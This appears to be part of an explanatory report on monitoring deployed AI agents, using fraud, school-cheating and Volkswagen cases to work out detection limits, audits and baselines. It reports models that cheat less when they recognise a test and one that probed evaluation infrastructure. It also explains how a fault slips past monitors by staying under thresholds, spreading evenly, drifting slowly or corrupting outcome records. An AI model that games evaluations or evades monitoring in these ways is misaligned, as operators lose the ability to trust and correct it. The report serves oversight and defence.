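Fraud investigators have long worked against people who study how fraud is detected. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) describes how criminals change their strategy whenever a detection method becomes known. Since 1970, for example, US law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Money launderers responded by splitting larger sums into deposits below that threshold at different banks.

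Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of six banks moves $54,000 without triggering a report. No single deposit looks odd. Investigators can find the pattern only by combining deposits, so they total the money entering an account over a short period, such as a day, and trace links between accounts and businesses. Banks that didn't share their data made this harder.

An operator who tests only individual slices can miss a fault that stays below the threshold in every slice but causes many defects in total, just as a bank that looks only at individual deposits can miss a large sum split into small ones. This is a good reason to also monitor the overall rate.

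Investigators also have a biased picture of launderers, because the successful ones are missing from the known cases. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. If so, a detector built from past cases will mainly catch incompetent ones. Similarly, an operator who designs slices around faults already found risks missing those that are better hidden.

### Comparing a card account with its peers

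Peer group analysis avoids fixed limits. For each credit card account, it finds a group of other accounts that have behaved similarly, then flags the account if its later behaviour departs strongly from theirs (Weston, Hand and colleagues, 2017, *Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group Analysis*). More traditional methods compare an account only with its own past.

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Mining-based Fraud Detection Research* (2010), Bolton and Hand's original version in 2001 used 13 weeks of spending to choose the peers and the following four weeks to look for a departure. Its suspicion score is a *t*-statistic, which is roughly

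*t* = (account's spending − peers' average spending) / standard deviation of the peers' spending.

Suppose an account's weekly spending rises from £200 to £320. If it is December and the account's peers now average £300 with a standard deviation of £60, the account is 0.33 standard deviations above their average and looks normal. If its peers still average £200 with a standard deviation of £40, it is 3 standard deviations above. A comparison with the account's own history would treat both cases the same.

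An operator could compare slices in this way, choosing as each slice's peers those whose defect rates had moved with its own in earlier months. Like the betting test between two groups, this would avoid a false alarm when all customers' tasks get harder.

The method is harder to game than a fixed limit because a thief controls the stolen card but not the cards it is compared with. That protection is weaker for an AI agent, since the same agent usually works in every slice. If training corrupts the metric in every slice, each slice will still look normal compared with the others.

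### Teachers who altered test answers

In Chicago, school staff could alter the test answers used to measure their performance. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of the city's elementary school classrooms each year, for example by correcting pupils' answer sheets. Fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how much cheating took place.

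Jacob and Levitt looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for four suspicious patterns in the answers:

- many pupils giving an identical block of answers
- answers that were unusually alike across the whole class
- answers that were much more alike on some questions than on others
- pupils who got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

In spring 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt test the method. It retested 117 classrooms three to four weeks after the original exam, using a different version, specially trained staff and closely guarded answer sheets. Seventy-six classrooms were under suspicion, and the other 41 were controls. Scores in some of the controls had risen sharply without suspicious answers, and Jacob and Levitt had picked the rest at random.

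The table gives average changes in reading scores, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year. The random group's figures combine reading and mathematics.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tips | 26.2 | −6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
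| Chosen at random | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a normal year's progress within weeks. Reduced effort on a retest that didn't count is unlikely to explain the fall, because it would have lowered the control groups' scores too, and those barely changed. The contrast was smaller in mathematics, where both groups with suspicious answers fell by more than 10 points and the classes with large gains but without suspicious answers fell by 3.3. The school system opened investigations into the 29 classrooms with the largest falls.

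An operator who examined only slices with many defects would never have looked at these classrooms, because cheating had made their results excellent. Unusually good slices therefore need checking too. But a good result shouldn't count as evidence of cheating by itself, because some classes made large gains honestly.

The retest also showed which warning signs worked. Identical blocks of answers predicted the falls in scores poorly, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating. The best single sign was a class that got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. An agent that passes difficult automated tests but fails simple ones might also be worth investigating, though operators would have to check this sign against independently graded work, as Jacob and Levitt did.

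### Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the standard laboratory emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during it, so the cars passed. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure three diesel cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so road driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results.

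Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used the software, after US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

The useful comparison was between laboratory and road results. Breaking down the laboratory results by engine, model or year would not have exposed the software, because every group passed. An operator can likewise compare an agent's results on its test suite with its results on similar live tasks, after adjusting for differences in difficulty.

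### Test awareness in current models

AI models now often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published its latest findings on this in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, its technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. In 96% of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

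The 96% doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might have the same thought just as often during real work. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), found that four older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did little better than chance at distinguishing realistic simulated tests from real use.

It matters more whether the belief changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, and the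 result comes from one artificial task, chosen because the added line had seemed especially revealing in earlier work. Still, a test that the model recognised could have measured a cheating rate of 7% when the rate was otherwise 34%.

Anthropic's own audits also link test awareness to behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge using readings of the model's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

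Real outcomes help because they don't depend on a convincing simulation. A customer whose refund never arrives will complain whether or not the agent thought the request was a test. After investigating real cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Real outcomes don't solve the problem entirely, since an agent might also recognise which live tasks someone is likely to check.

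### What two layers of monitoring leave uncaught

Monitoring both the overall defect rate and the rate in each slice limits how many defects even an adaptive agent could add without triggering an alarm. Suppose the 200,000 monthly tasks are split evenly into 200 slices of 1,000. Based on the minimum detectable differences given earlier, the overall test has an 80% chance of catching a fault that adds about 270 defects a month. The test on a single slice, which uses a stricter threshold, has the same chance of catching a fault that adds about 33 defects a month to that slice.

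A fault could also fall between these extremes. The table shows how many extra defects it takes for at least one of the tests to catch the fault in 80% of months:

| Slices that share the fault equally | Extra defects a month | Extra defects per slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 33 |
| 10 | about 155 | 16 |
| 50 | about 265 | 5 |
| All 200 | about 270 | 1.4 |

The tests on slices can catch a concentrated fault. Spreading the fault exposes it to the overall test instead, and although it is hardest to find when spread evenly, even then it reaches the limit at about 270 defects, or 2.7% of the 10,000 the agent normally produces.

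These limits are probabilistic, so a fault that adds 270 defects a month would still raise no alarm in one month out of five, and a fault that adds 100 would raise none in more than four out of five. If the fault persists, a test on a whole year's data would have an 80% chance of catching an evenly spread fault of about 80 defects a month, provided the tasks didn't become harder or easier over the year.

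The limits are looser when tasks are related. With the earlier design effect of 2.9, where each user sent 20 similar tasks, the overall limit would rise from 270 to about 460 and the limit for one slice from 33 to about 57. The limits also count every defect equally, regardless of severity. Thirty deleted databases would do far more harm than thirty misquoted deadlines, but either would fit under the limit for a single slice.

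### When the limits fail

The limits apply only to changes from a fault-free baseline. If an evenly spread fault has caused 300 extra defects a month since launch, the operator's measured baseline of 5.15% will already include them, so every later month will look normal. If the fault is in one slice, comparing that slice with others can still reveal it.

A baseline that the operator keeps updating can gradually absorb a fault. Suppose an evenly spread fault adds 30 more defects each month than the month before. A comparison with the previous month would flag each step only about 4% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of 2.5%. By the twelfth month the fault would be adding 360 defects a month, and a comparison with a well-measured baseline from launch would flag that month about 96% of the time.

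Fraud investigators can't simply freeze their baselines, because honest customers also change their habits. Bolton and Hand cite a proposal to leave very suspicious scores out of the updates, but that wouldn't keep out a fault that grows in small steps. An operator can keep both a frozen baseline and an updated one, and investigate when the agent looks normal compared with last month but not compared with its launch.

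If the slices are badly drawn, the lower limit, which applies to a single slice, no longer holds. Suppose the agent fails on all 100 monthly tasks that share an unrecorded feature, and these tasks are scattered across all the slices. This adds about 95 defects, nearly three times the limit for one slice, but no slice gains more than one or two. The overall test would catch the fault in only about one month in six. The total number of extra defects is still limited to 270, but that limit does not restrict how badly the agent treats the people affected.

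If the agent can influence the outcome record, neither limit holds. If the real defect rate doubled from 5% to 10% while the share of defects recorded fell from all to half, the dashboard would still show 5%, and the operator would miss the 10,000 extra defects a month.

Agents sometimes target the systems that score them. AISI describes a model that was given a test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to gain access to the evaluation infrastructure from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating on evaluations as lower bounds, because the monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

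### Random audits

Having experts check a random sample of the agent's actual work protects against a corrupted record. The operator should choose the sample after the agent has finished, so that the agent cannot know which tasks the experts will check.

In the earlier training example, the judge's defect rate was 0.9% whether training had fixed the faults or hidden half of them. An audit of 2,000 random tasks would find about 28 defects in the first case and 64 in the second, a difference too large to be due to chance. In either case, it would also show that the judge had recorded only about 18 of the defects.

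Audits are much less sensitive than the full record. With a 5% baseline, an audit of 2,000 tasks can reliably detect a rise of about 1.4 points, or 2,800 extra defects a month across the whole workload. That is ten times the smallest increase the full record can reliably detect in the overall rate. Pooling a year of audits lowers the detectable increase to about 800 defects a month. An operator therefore needs the full record to catch small changes, and audits to check whether the record still measures what it used to.

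Random audits also find repeated serious acts. If the operator audits 1% of tasks and an agent does something seriously wrong in 100 of them, the chance that at least one turns up in the sample is 63%. For a single act, the chance is 1%.

Some audits should target slices with surprisingly good results, as the Chicago retests did. The operator should analyse these audits separately from the random sample, because combining the two would distort the picture of the agent's work as a whole.

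### Undisclosed and changing slices

An operator can keep its slices secret and change them regularly. This makes it harder for an agent to predict which groups the operator will compare, and harder for a developer to tune the agent until those groups look equal. If the old logs contain the necessary features, the operator can apply each new set of slices to them and still compare results with earlier months.

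Bolton and Hand show that secrecy makes published fraud research hard to assess. Researchers share few data sets or detailed methods, because publishing them would help criminals. Customers and regulators would likewise find it hard to check secret slices. Secrets can also leak. Money launderers often have contacts inside banks who tell them about the checks, and an agent with access to a company's files might come across the monitoring plan. One compromise is to publish the outcomes and the general method but not the current list of slices.

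The operator should also keep the old slices. Established fraud checks still catch new criminals who don't know about them, and old slices may likewise catch an old fault in a new model version. But each added slice makes the correction for multiple comparisons stricter, so the operator can't keep adding them indefinitely.

Changing the slices does nothing about a corrupted outcome, which can hide faults however the operator divides the tasks.

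### Outcomes that other people record

The Chicago retests and the Volkswagen road tests worked because people outside the classroom and the carmaker took the measurements. An operator can similarly rely on events that the agent doesn't record, such as a customer reopening a ticket, a bank reversing a payment or another team rewriting some code. The agent should not be allowed to edit these records or handle the follow-up requests that generate them.

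These outcomes arrive late and miss faults that nobody notices, and the agent can also influence them to some extent. A support agent that persuades a customer that no refund is due prevents both the refund and the complaint. Expert checks of tasks that drew no complaint would reveal this.

An outcome remains an independent check only while it stays out of training. If a developer starts to reward an agent for fewer reopened tickets, the number of reopened tickets will begin to lose its value as a measure, just as thumbs-up ratings did. The operator should therefore keep at least one outcome out of training and ask its supplier which outcomes it has trained on.

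### Comparison with other models

When the agent's own history already contains the fault, another model can serve as the baseline, as the BMW did for the Volkswagens. The operator could send 2,000 randomly chosen tasks a month to a different model and have the same experts grade a sample of each model's work without knowing which model did it. Random assignment gives both models about the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

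If the outcome record is trustworthy for both models, the operator can compare the 2,000 tasks with all the rest and would reliably notice a gap of about 1.4 percentage points. This comparison would expose a serious fault dating from launch, but not the evenly spread one that raised the baseline from 5% to 5.15%. Comparing the two models slice by slice can reveal more. If both do worse on Portuguese refunds, those tasks are probably harder, but if only one does, that model is more likely to be at fault.

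Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers often train them on similar data and reward similar behaviour. Two models that both learned to please users could flatter them equally, and comparing the two would show no difference.
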